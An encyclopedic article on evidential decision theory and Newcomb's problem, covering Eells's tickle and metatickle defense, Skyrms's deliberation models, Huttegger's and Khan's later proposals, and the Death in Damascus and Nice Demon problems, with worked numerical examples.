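# The tickle defense and ratificationism: evidential decision theory and the case for taking both boxes

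## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act

The tickle defense and ratificationism are two proposals from the early 1980s in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given her beliefs and desires. Both concern evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out that theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It appears to lead to the wrong choice in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, where it favors taking one box and leaving behind a second box with money in plain sight. Jeffrey and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, thought that taking both boxes was right, and each looked for a way to reach that answer without adding the notion of cause to the theory.

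### The boxes and the predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 paper. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is inside.

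| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each column is a state, meaning a way the world may already be, which the act cannot change. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one in either column, so it dominates taking one, which means it does better in every state. According to the principle of dominance as Eells states it in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), an agent should perform the act that leaves her better off in each state, provided that her act has no causal effect on which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this proviso matters with the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats the result as fixed, when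 studying would raise his chance of passing. The agent in Newcomb's problem does not make this mistake, because the predictor has already determined what is in the boxes.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a further argument for two-boxing, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or contains the million. She can work out this advice without hearing it, so she may as well follow it even if the friend does not exist.

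### Evidential value and causal value

So far the predictor's record has played no part in the reasoning. Evidential decision theory brings it in through the probabilities. The evidential value of an act, V, is the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state given the act. The causal value, U, is the same average weighted by the plain probability of each state. (This simple formula for U is correct only where the act cannot influence the states, as here.) Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the two letters in 1978 to separate an act's worth as news from its power to achieve the agent's goals. With two states, S₁ and S₂, the formulas are:

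V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × D(A & S₂)

U(A) = P(S₁) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × D(A & S₂)

Here P(S | A) is the agent's probability for state S given act A, and D(A & S) is how much she values the outcome of A in S. Let dollars measure that value, and suppose, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, does, that she believes the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice she makes. Then:

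V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore seems to recommend one box by a wide margin. To work out U, write p for the plain probability that the million is in the box:

U(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is, so an agent gets the same recommendation whether they are nearly sure that the opaque box is empty or nearly sure that it is full.

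The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. As Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, V favors one box whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A predictor who is right 51 times in 100 easily meets this condition. If there is no predictor, and the agent's choice is no evidence about the box, then P(S | A) equals P(S) for each state. V and U are then equal, and both favor two boxes.

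Two-boxers can accept every probability in the calculation of V, but they deny that those probabilities should guide the choice. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) makes the point with a bet. An agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not find the million, and if she had taken one box, she should have bet that she would. Yet she has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

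One-boxers can answer that they end up richer, averaging $900,000 with this predictor against $101,000 for two-boxers, and that money was all anyone wanted. Wells replies in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that one-boxers owe their wealth to better opportunities, because they usually faced a full box and two-boxers usually faced an empty one. Lewis, also a two-boxer, conceded in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply, and called the dispute a standoff.

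### Common cause and screening off

If the act has no influence on what is in the box, something else must explain why the two are correlated. The usual explanation is a common cause, a factor that influences both. For example, the predictor may have scanned the agent's brain the night before and found the condition that would later lead her to take one box. That condition causes her choice and also, through the prediction, leads the predictor to put the million in the box.

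Philosophers often explain the structure with a medical story. The story is fictional, and smoking does cause cancer. In the 1950s, however, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines people to smoke and separately makes them prone to cancer, and tobacco companies promoted the same idea to protect their profits. Suppose, contrary to fact, that the hypothesis is true and that smoking itself harms nobody. In *Decision*, Jeffrey gives it numbers. Three people in ten carry the gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of smoking and everyone else a 50% chance. Carriers have a 20% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance, whether or not they smoke. In a population of 10,000 these figures give:

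| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 2,700 | 540 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Non-carriers | 3,500 | 35 (1%) | 3,500 | 35 (1%) |
| Everyone | 6,200 | 575 (9.3%) | 3,800 | 95 (2.5%) |

In the population as a whole, smokers get cancer almost four times as often as non-smokers. Among carriers alone there is no difference, and among non-carriers there is none either. Smoking is evidence of cancer only because it is evidence of the gene. A fact screens off a state from an act if, once the fact is known, the act gives no further evidence about the state. Here, the fact that someone carries the gene screens off cancer from smoking:

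P(cancer | smoking & gene) = P(cancer | gene)

The same holds for the fact that someone does not carry it.

Screening off changes which act has the higher V. Suppose an agent enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer. She assigns 100 to smoking without cancer, 95 to abstaining without cancer, 1 to smoking with cancer and 0 to abstaining with cancer, which reproduces the margins in Jeffrey's example. Smoking dominates, since it is better by 5 if she is free of cancer and by 1 if she is not. But while she does not know whether she has the gene, V is about 90.8 for smoking and 92.6 for abstaining, so evidential decision theory recommends abstaining. If she learns that she is a carrier, V becomes 80.2 for smoking and 76 for abstaining. If she learns that she is not, the figures are about 99 and 94. Smoking has the higher V whichever she learns, and it has the higher U even before she learns.

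The ignorant smoker gives critics of evidential decision theory a stronger case than the boxes do. Many people are drawn to one-boxing, but almost everyone agrees on what the agent should do in cases like the smoker's, as Eells observes. If she abstained, she would give up a pleasure without changing her genes. Stalnaker remarked that when an act is merely a sign of a desirable state, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for performing it. In another 1981 paper, Lewis accused the theory of commending an irrational policy of "managing the news".

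### Why the problem threatens Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey deliberately left out causal notions. In the earlier theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, states have probabilities but acts do not, and anyone applying the theory must first find states that the agent cannot influence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which the probabilities of the states depend on the act, without using causal vocabulary. Jeffrey therefore treated an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, and gave it a probability like any other proposition. The formula for V requires that probability to be above zero, because P(S | A) is defined as P(S & A) divided by P(A). Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deliberating. If they are right, she cannot use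 the formula to decide between the options in Newcomb's problem.

Eells adapts an example from Jeffrey's book in which a dinner guest must bring white or red wine but has forgotten whether the hosts plan chicken or beef. White with chicken is worth 10, white with beef −10, red with chicken 0 and red with beef 10. If chicken has a probability of 0.6 whatever the guest brings, white has an expected value of 2 and red has 4. But suppose the hosts may adapt the menu to the wine, so that chicken has a probability of 0.9 given white and 0.3 given red. The expected values are then 8 for white and 7 for red, so the guest should bring white. The method accounts for the hosts' readiness to adapt through the conditional probabilities alone, so the guest needs no theory of causation.

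The absence of causal notions was a large part of the theory's appeal. Probability has clear mathematical rules, while philosophers still dispute what a cause is. Schwarz's chapter cites Bertrand Russell's wish to expel the word "cause" from philosophy. According to the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey counted this absence among the theory's main virtues.

In Newcomb's problem, this virtue becomes a weakness. A conditional probability measures how strongly an act and a state go together, whether the act promotes the state or the two merely share a cause. White wine makes chicken more probable because the hosts respond to the bottle, while one-boxing makes the million more probable because both stem from an earlier condition of the agent. The formula for V treats the two cases alike. If Jeffrey added a rule to distinguish them by their causes, the theory would lose the feature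 that set it apart. Without such a rule, it seemed bound to recommend one box.

### Three responses

A defender of evidential decision theory can argue that one-boxing is rational, as Terence Horgan, Paul Horwich and Arif Ahmed have done. The defender must then also address the case of the smoker, where few people accept the corresponding verdict that the smoker should abstain.

Another response is to add causal notions. In his letter, Stalnaker proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to perform A, S would hold". Since the choice does not affect whether the million is there, the probability that it would be there is the same for both acts, and two-boxing has the higher expected value. Gibbard and Harper developed this proposal, and Skyrms and Lewis devised versions that build the causal facts into the states. These theories came to be called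 causal decision theory, and they all agree with U in Newcomb's problem.

Eells and Jeffrey took the remaining course, which is to show that a theory without causal notions, properly applied, recommends two boxes. Eells argued that success here would have important advantages over the causal approach, and that maximizing V really gives the same prescriptions as dominance. Jeffrey's position may surprise readers who know him as the founder of evidential decision theory, but the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in a reissue of Eells's book confirms that he never defended one-boxing and thought that causal decision theory gave the right answer. (In *Decision*, a later work, he came to doubt that Newcomb problems are genuine decision problems at all.)

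Learning about the gene was enough to reverse V's ranking of the smoker's options, without adding a causal term to the formula. But an agent facing the two boxes has no brain scan, just as an ordinary smoker has no genetic test. Eells argued that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires can replace the test and remove the correlation between act and state. Jeffrey changed the decision rule so that an agent should choose only what she would still choose after deciding on it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, a paper on both proposals, accordingly distinguishes a defense of evidential decision theory "unrevised" from a conservative revision of it.

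## Eells's argument that self-knowledge removes the correlation

### From tickle to metatickle

The simplest version of Eells's idea, which he describes in *A general defense of PMCEU* (2016), a chapter of the reissued book, relies on a bodily sensation. PMCEU is the "principle of maximizing conditional expected utility", the rule of choosing the act with the highest V. Suppose that a lesion hardens people's arteries and also leads them to eat food high in cholesterol, while the food itself is harmless. A man who would enjoy eggs benedict is then in the smoker's position. Now suppose that the lesion affects diet by producing a tickle in the taste buds, and that the man knows this and can tell whether he has the tickle. He can then infer whether he has the lesion, so ordering the eggs gives him no further evidence about his arteries, and ordering them has the higher V.

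Huttegger gives a version for Newcomb's problem, in which the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger if the million is in the box and nothing if it is not. Once she has checked her finger, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so V favors taking both boxes by $1,000.

But most cases include no such sensation. A gene could make people more likely to smoke without causing any feeling they would recognize as its sign, and a brain scan could detect something the agent never notices. Adding a tickle changes the problem, and a critic can respond by specifying that the agent feels no tickle.

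Eells therefore looked for something that every rational agent has and that could play the same role as a tickle. This was the metatickle, a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Critics addressed the tickle and metatickle versions separately. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983), and a 1985 anthology reprinted it with a postscript by Jackson on metatickles and a reply by Eells.

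### The premises

Eells starts from the way in which a common cause could affect the choice of a rational person. Such a person does what she judges best in the light of her beliefs and desires. If a gene or a brain condition influences her choice, it must do so by influencing those beliefs and desires. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Eells assumes that the cause gives her attitudes whose rational evaluation "leads to the conclusion that the symptomatic act is the best act". (A symptomatic act is one that indicates the presence of the common cause, as smoking indicates the gene.)

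The agent must also believe that the cause works in this way. V depends on her own probabilities, so a fact about causes that she has never considered cannot change it. If she suspected that the gene could make her smoke regardless of what she thought or wanted, she would still treat smoking as evidence of the gene.

Next, she must know her relevant beliefs and desires (R is their full description). She does not need to know whether the common cause is present, and in this respect a metatickle differs from the tickle in the taste buds. For example, a woman who knows that she craves cigarettes may think it 60% likely that she carries the gene. If the gene affects smoking only through the craving, she will still think it 60% likely after lighting a cigarette.

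Finally, Eells assumed in 1982 that the common cause screens off its effects from each other, as the gene screens off cancer from smoking. Write C for the common cause, A for the act and S for the state. The argument then takes three steps:

P(C | A & R) = P(C | R)

P(S | A & C & R) = P(S | C & R)

P(S | A & R) = P(S | R)

The first line holds because C affects the act only through R, so an agent who already knows R learns nothing about C from the act. The second holds, whether C is present or absent, because the act and the state are linked only through C. The third follows from the other two. Her act could be evidence about the state only by being evidence about C, and once she knows R, it is no longer evidence about C. V therefore gives each state the same weight as U does, so both favor taking two boxes.

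Eells acknowledged that these assumptions were idealizations. *A general defense of PMCEU* replaces them with weaker ones that allow any number of states and acts, and offers two theorems meant to show that V gives the right answer wherever causal decision theory does. Later, Eells and Elliott Sober dropped the assumption that a common cause screens off its effects. Their *Common causes and decision theory* (1986) rests the defense on claims about rational deliberation rather than about the nature of causes.

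That makes the claims about deliberation more important. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) summarizes them as saying that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she knows this, and that she is aware enough of all three. Armendt doubts that practical rationality obviously requires either the dependence or the awareness. People can choose rationally and still judge their own motives poorly.

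### A worked example

Suppose that people who face the boxes are in one of two equally common states of mind, one typical of one-boxers and the other of two-boxers, and that the predictor scans for them. The million is in the box with probability 0.9 if the agent is in the one-boxer's state of mind and 0.1 if she is in the two-boxer's. People act in keeping with their state of mind 95% of the time, and the exceptions are independent of what is in the box.

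Before the agent knows her own state of mind, her act is good evidence of it. If she takes one box, she is 95% likely to be in the one-boxer's state of mind, and if she takes both, she is 95% likely to be in the two-boxer's. The probability of the million is therefore:

P(million | one box) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

P(million | two boxes) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

These figures make one box worth 860,000 and two boxes worth 141,000. Then she reflects and recognizes which state of mind she is in:

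| What she knows | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her state of mind | 860,000 | 141,000 |
| She is in the one-boxer's state of mind | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| She is in the two-boxer's state of mind | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Whichever state of mind the agent discovers she is in, taking both boxes has an expected payoff 1,000 higher than taking one. The 719,000 advantage for taking one box came entirely from comparing people in different states of mind. Most people who take one box have a 90% chance of the million, while most who take both have a 10% chance. An agent who knows her own state of mind compares only the options open to someone in that state, and her chance of finding the million is the same for both.

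### Whether the argument undermines itself

In the example, the common cause is supposed to give some rational people attitudes that make one-boxing the best choice. But if self-knowledge always gives two-boxing the higher V, a rational agent who knows her own mind will take both boxes in either state of mind. It is then hard to see how the one-boxer's state of mind could lead her to take one box 95% of the time.

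This difficulty doesn't arise in the smoker's case, because the gene can work by changing what people want. Suppose carriers love cigarettes and non-carriers find them unpleasant. Rational carriers will smoke and rational non-carriers will abstain, even if they all know their own tastes perfectly. Smoking and cancer remain correlated in the population, but someone who knows her tastes learns nothing about her health by smoking.

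In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants more money, so the two states of mind must differ in something other than desires, perhaps in how much people trust the predictor's record. Those who trust it calculate V without further reflection and take one box, while those who distrust it take both. The predictor detects the trust or distrust and fills the boxes accordingly. An agent with full self-knowledge sees which group she began in, works out the odds for her box, and takes both boxes in either case. Her act is no evidence about the box, as Eells claimed, but the reason is now that her reflection has overridden her original state of mind, which no longer leads her to a particular choice.

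The difficulty does not refute the claim that act and state become independent, but it shows that the predictor's success with unreflective people gives a reflective agent little reason to see her own act as evidence in the first place. If the predictor is also good at forecasting reflective agents, they can expect to find the opaque box empty and get $1,000, because they all take both boxes.

The argument now depends on which beliefs and desires R describes. Huttegger finds Eells's basic argument unclear about whether these are the attitudes the agent starts with or those she acquires while deliberating, though Eells did try to separate conscious from unconscious beliefs in the longer version. In *The Logic of Decision Defended* (1981), Jeffrey explicitly held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not on her initial ones. This avoids the conflict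 between early and late attitudes, but it needs an account of how deliberation reaches its end, which Skyrms and Eells went on to debate.

### Agents who lack self-knowledge

In the 1981 paper where he criticized evidential decision theory as a policy of managing the news, Lewis granted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But many agents are only partly rational, and they too have better and worse options. A smoker who is confused about her own cravings still has no good reason to give up a harmless pleasure. Causal decision theory correctly ranks smoking above abstaining even while she is confused, whereas evidential decision theory does so only once she understands herself.

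Eells took this objection seriously. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his 1985 remark that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated agents as well, and suggests that the same wish may have drawn Jeffrey toward changing the decision rule.

In the worked example, being "aware enough" of one's attitudes means being almost certain of them, because a million dollars is at stake against a thousand. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that she is in the one-boxer's state of mind. Taking both boxes would still be a sign that she had misjudged herself, and would lower her probability for that state of mind to about 84%. Taking one box then has the higher expected value by about $127,000. Even if she is 99.99% sure, taking one box is still better by about $500, and taking both boxes is better only when she is a little surer than that.

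Huttegger sets such agents aside because the aim of comparing evidential and causal decision theory is to study each at its best, which means assuming that the agent uses all the information available to her. That includes information about her own mind, which she can get through reflection. Reflection takes real people time and effort, but accounting for that is a task for theories of limited rationality.

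This reply is fair if the question is whether the two theories disagree about ideal agents. It does not answer Lewis's complaint, which is about what an agent should do when she falls short of the ideal. Causal expected utility, U, recommends two boxes at every level of self-knowledge, so a causal decision theorist does not have to treat ideal and non-ideal agents separately.

### Seidenfeld's objections

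Teddy Seidenfeld, another critic of the 1980s, doubted that the argument works even for ideal agents. In one of his objections, the agent believes that the predictor is infallible. She is therefore certain that the opaque box contains the million if she takes one box and nothing if she takes both. Further information cannot change a probability of 1 or 0, as long as it leaves both acts possible. So even if she learns everything about her beliefs and desires, V will still be 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two.

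Eells can answer that an agent who believes the predictor is infallible does not accept his premises. If a common cause affects her act only through her attitudes, and she might not do what they recommend, then a predictor who reads only her attitudes will sometimes be wrong. She believes instead that the forecast matches her act even when she departs from her attitudes. This answer is consistent, but it means that the defense does not cover infallible predictors.

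Seidenfeld also objected that a calculation is not new evidence. In standard probability theory, an agent changes her probabilities when she learns something new. When she calculates V from her existing beliefs and desires, she only draws a consequence of them, and an ideally rational agent would already be certain of all such consequences.

This objection has less force against the 1982 argument than it first appears. There the agent learns R, and which attitudes she has is a matter of fact, not arithmetic. If she is so ideal that she knew R from the start, her act was never evidence for her, and there was no correlation to remove. The objection is more serious for versions in which she changes her probabilities by observing her own calculations. Defending those versions requires explaining how her leaning toward an act can count as information about the boxes.

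The remaining objection is that full self-knowledge leaves the agent nothing to decide. If she knows her beliefs and desires and knows that she will act on them rationally, she can deduce what she will do. The other act then has probability zero, so its V is undefined and she cannot compare her options.

In a 1984 paper that Huttegger cites, Eells says that at the moment of choice the agent's probability of taking both boxes will be very close to 1 or 0, but need not reach either. She can therefore still calculate V for an act that she regards as extremely unlikely. However, that V now depends on what would be true if she failed to do what her reasoning recommends. The calculation gives the right answer only if such failures are unrelated to the contents of the box, a condition that Armendt disputes.

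### Why Ahmed accepts the defense for smokers only

Ahmed, the one-boxer mentioned earlier, uses the tickle defense more narrowly in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He relies on it in medical cases, where it allows evidential decision theory to recommend smoking, but he still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

In the chapter *Newcomb's paradox*, Eells treats the box problem as having the same structure as his less fantastic cases. Whether he was right depends on how the correlation arises. In a medical case, the obvious way for a gene to make people smoke is to make them want to. An agent usually knows how much she wants a cigarette, and once she takes this into account, she has no reason, given the story, to treat smoking as a further sign of the gene.

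The story specifies the predictor's record of success but not what the predictor looks at. If the scan detects only beliefs and desires, Eells's argument applies. But it may also detect habits or impulses that influence the choice and that the agent could not report. Suppose again that the agent knows she is in the one-boxer's state of mind, and that among people in that state, the million is present for 92% of those who take one box and 52% of those who take both. The million is still present for 90% of the whole group, because 95% of them take one box. But V is now 920,000 for one box and 521,000 for two, so the agent's knowledge of her state of mind has not removed the conflict.

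Eells could insist that a rational agent's choices have no such hidden sources. But the agent may have good evidence that they do, if she knows that the predictor has done well even among people who shared her beliefs and desires. Ahmed's recommendation to take one box makes sense for her, given his view that evidence about outcomes is what matters in a choice.

The payoffs also make the medical cases easier for the defense than Newcomb's problem. With the values given earlier for the smoker, smoking has the higher V as long as it raises her probability of cancer by less than about four percentage points once she has taken her cravings into account. Even imperfect knowledge of her own desires may keep the increase below that threshold. In Newcomb's problem, the margin is only a tenth of a percentage point.

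## Whether deliberation ends in taking both boxes

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey at first explained how an agent gets from her initial beliefs and desires to the ones she finally acts on. Huttegger considers this the most glaring gap in the defense. If the agent can think carefully about the boxes and still treat her act as evidence of what they contain, Eells's argument describes a state of mind she may never reach.

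Brian Skyrms argued that deliberation can change the agent's probabilities even though she makes no new observations, because it involves a feedback loop. She starts out unsure what she will do and gives each act a probability. As she comes to think one-boxing more likely, she also comes to think it more likely that the million is there. This may change how she values the acts. Since she expects to choose the act she values most, she uses the new values to revise her probabilities for the acts, and the loop repeats.

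This partly answers Seidenfeld's objection about calculations, because a less than ideal agent learns something new when she finds out which way she is leaning.

### Stuck just short of certainty

Skyrms modeled the loop mathematically in 1982. Let x be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. x rises while two-boxing has the higher V, falls while one-boxing does, and stays constant when the two acts have equal V. The agent treats the current values as her best estimates of the final ones, so she grows more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher V.

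This rule alone leads to one-boxing. If the probability of the million stays at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, the expected value of one-boxing is $799,000 higher at every stage, and x falls to zero. But according to Eells, the correlation should weaken as the agent learns about her own attitudes. Skyrms therefore assumed that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches either 0 or 1. This matches what Eells and Jeffrey had said about the end of deliberation, when they expected the agent to be almost certain of her choice.

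The gap does not have to close completely for two-boxing to move ahead:

V(two boxes) − V(one box) = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × gap

The two values are therefore equal at the earlier threshold of 0.001. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) generalizes this threshold as the sure extra payment divided by the difference that the opaque box's contents make to the payoff.

To see what happens, suppose the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), which makes it 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided:

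| Probability of taking both boxes (x) | Gap | Lead of one-boxing in V |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 10% | 0.288 | $287,000 |
| 1% | 0.032 | $30,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.0032 | $2,200 |
| 0.031% | 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | −$680 |

An undecided agent moves down the table, growing more confident that she will take one box, until she is about 99.97% sure. She stops there because if she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and her confidence would fall, and if she became less sure, one-boxing would look better and her confidence would rise again. Skyrms describes her as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts" in a line Huttegger quotes from the 1982 paper.

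In the model, an agent can also end up certain of taking both boxes, but with this formula she must start out more than about 99.97% sure that she will. Anyone who starts out less sure than that, but not certain of taking only one box, ends up at the sticking point.

The defense fails here, even though the agent never quite settles on one box. The two acts have equal V at the sticking point, so evidential decision theory permits either, whereas causal decision theory never permits one-boxing. If she deliberated by the same rule using U instead of V, two-boxing would always be ahead by $1,000, and x would rise to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1. According to *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993), Skyrms's comparison of the two kinds of deliberation undercut the hope that evidential decision theory would reliably agree with causal decision theory.

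### Eells's reply

Eells responded in 1984 with his own model of deliberation, continual conditional expected utility maximization. He kept the assumption that the correlation disappears as the agent nears certainty, but dropped Skyrms's rule for how x changes. In Eells's model, an agent may also feel some urgency to act. The sooner she wants to decide, the more she avoids indecision late in deliberation. She therefore does not stay at the sticking point, and Eells argued that she ends up taking both boxes.

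Huttegger objects that this changes the theory too much. The project was to show that a minimally altered evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory. How much an agent hurries or procrastinates is not part of the preferences used to calculate V. If it affects what she chooses, she is following a new theory in which V is one factor.

Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would favor two boxes over one. In the example above, the agent is already 99.97% sure that she will take one box, so taking one box would be the quickest way to end her indecision.

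### Letting the correlation keep fading

Huttegger's own 2023 proposal keeps Skyrms's rule for x but changes the assumption about the correlation. Skyrms tied the gap to the agent's confidence about her act, so the gap stops shrinking when her confidence stops changing. But the metatickle was supposed to remove the correlation by giving her knowledge of her attitudes, and she can gain that knowledge while she is still undecided. At the point where deliberation stalls in Skyrms's model, the act is still evidence about what is in the box, which suggests that she has more to learn about herself.

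In the new model, the two conditional probabilities therefore move toward each other during deliberation, whatever the value of x, and stay equal once they meet. Suppose that they start at 0.9 and 0.1 and that each round of reflection halves the gap. For the first nine rounds one-boxing is ahead, and the agent leans increasingly toward it. In the tenth round the gap falls below 0.001, and two-boxing moves ahead and stays there. She then reverses direction and eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

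Skyrms's agent stops deliberating when the two values are equal, but Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop there. As long as act and state are still correlated, further reflection may turn up something relevant to the choice. Even if she paused at the tie, any further weakening of the correlation would give two-boxing the higher value.

The result does not depend on a particular formula for how fast the gap shrinks, and the gap need not close completely as long as it falls below 0.001 and stays there. The model also leaves open what the agent finally believes about the box. In the simplest version, the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, so they meet at one half, and she ends up certain of taking both boxes while giving even odds that the million is there. This would be a strange opinion for someone who trusts the predictor, but Huttegger shows that it is a by-product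 of the simplification. If the two probabilities can vary separately, deliberation can end with the agent certain both that she will take two boxes and that the opaque box is empty.

Whether the gap shrinks far enough depends on what the agent believes about herself. Huttegger says that she acts with integrity if her choice rests only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If she believes this of herself, her act gives her no new evidence once she fully knows her attitudes. But she may believe that hidden factors also influence her and that the predictor can detect them, as in the earlier case of habits the agent could not report. Reflection then leaves part of the correlation in place, and if that part is large enough, she takes one box. Deliberation may also cycle without producing new information.

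Huttegger grants that believing in such hidden factors is not obviously irrational. However, an agent who believes in them sees herself partly as an observer would, as someone whose reasons do not fully explain her behavior. A causal decision theorist can be in the same position. She will still take both boxes, but without believing that her reasons alone determined the choice.

Integrity requires the agent to have access to her attitudes, but she does not have to be able to put them into words. Huttegger draws here on Stalnaker's observation that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

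The model shows that an evidential deliberator can end up taking both boxes without any pressure to decide. But it assumes that the correlation fades, so it gives no independent reason to expect this. The case for that assumption is still Eells's claim that a rational agent's choice comes only from attitudes she can know.

### When each choice is evidence against itself

Khan tested Huttegger's model on a problem called Death in Damascus. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Survival is worth 10 to her, death 0, and the journey costs 1:

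| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Neither act dominates. If Tereza leans toward staying in Damascus, that is evidence that Death will be there, so fleeing looks better, and the reverse holds if she leans toward fleeing. Before any deliberation, evidential decision theory recommends staying, because Death will probably find her wherever she goes and staying spares her the journey. If he is 99% reliable, V is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing.

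Neither act is stable for an agent who deliberates with U, so she ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing below one half. Khan gives 0.474, but the payoffs in the table and a 99% reliable Death yield about 0.449. Khan asks whether Huttegger's evidential deliberator would end up in the same state.

She usually does not. Staying has the higher V when the probabilities of Death being in Aleppo given staying and given fleeing add up to more than 0.9, and fleeing has the higher V when they add up to less. Khan considers what happens if the two probabilities approach each other by equal steps, which seems reasonable because both reflect the same confidence in Death's foresight. One rises as the other falls, so their sum stays the same. Tereza starts with 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, and deliberation moves both to 0.5, which removes the correlation. V is then 5 for staying and 4 for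 fleeing, so staying is still ahead by 1, as it was at the start.

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential deliberator's choice depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and deliberation reduces that difference until she prefers two-boxing. Her choice in Death in Damascus depends on their sum, which need not change. She could still match the causal deliberator if the probabilities moved by unequal steps, but only if their speed relative to x brought her to independence at exactly the right point. Khan finds this reconciliation forced. Armendt had remarked in 1988, about a different unstable problem, that the course of deliberation depends on many details of the agent's beliefs and on how she learns from observing herself.

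Tereza's final beliefs are also hard to accept. She is certain that she will stay in Damascus but gives Death only an even chance of being there, although she began by thinking him 99% reliable. Huttegger could treat the even odds as harmless in Newcomb's problem, but here they affect the decision, because whether Tereza should stay depends on where Death is.

### The Nice Demon

Khan's result concerns one model of deliberation, but Skyrms had proved a more general theorem in 1990, using a problem in which a demon wants to reward the agent. The demon predicts which of two acts she will perform and arranges the state so that she gains if the prediction is right. She gets 1 if it correctly predicts act 1, 2 if it correctly predicts act 2, and nothing if it is wrong. She is certain that the demon has predicted correctly and initially thinks it 90% likely that it predicted act 1.

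V is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, because she is sure to receive the reward for whichever act she performs. U is 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, because the demon has probably set things up for act 1. The theorem concerns whether deliberation could make V and U equal.

Skyrms allows almost any process of deliberation that meets two conditions. The probabilities of the states given the acts must change continuously, so that agreement does not appear by a sudden jump at the end. The agent must also not be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which she is bound to lose money. The second condition prevents her from ever coming to doubt the demon. At the start she thinks that a bet paying $1 if the demon is wrong is worthless, so she would give it away. If she later thought an error possible, she would pay to get the bet back and so lose money whatever happened.

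She therefore remains certain that the demon is right, and V stays at 1 and 2 throughout. U changes as she approaches a decision:

| | V(act 1) | V(act 2) | U(act 1) | U(act 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| As she becomes certain of act 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| As she becomes certain of act 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In either case, V and U end up assigning the same value to the act she is about to perform, but they still assign different values to the alternative. If she is about to perform act 1, they even rank the acts differently. No process that meets Skyrms's two conditions can make V and U agree in the end for every consistent set of initial beliefs.

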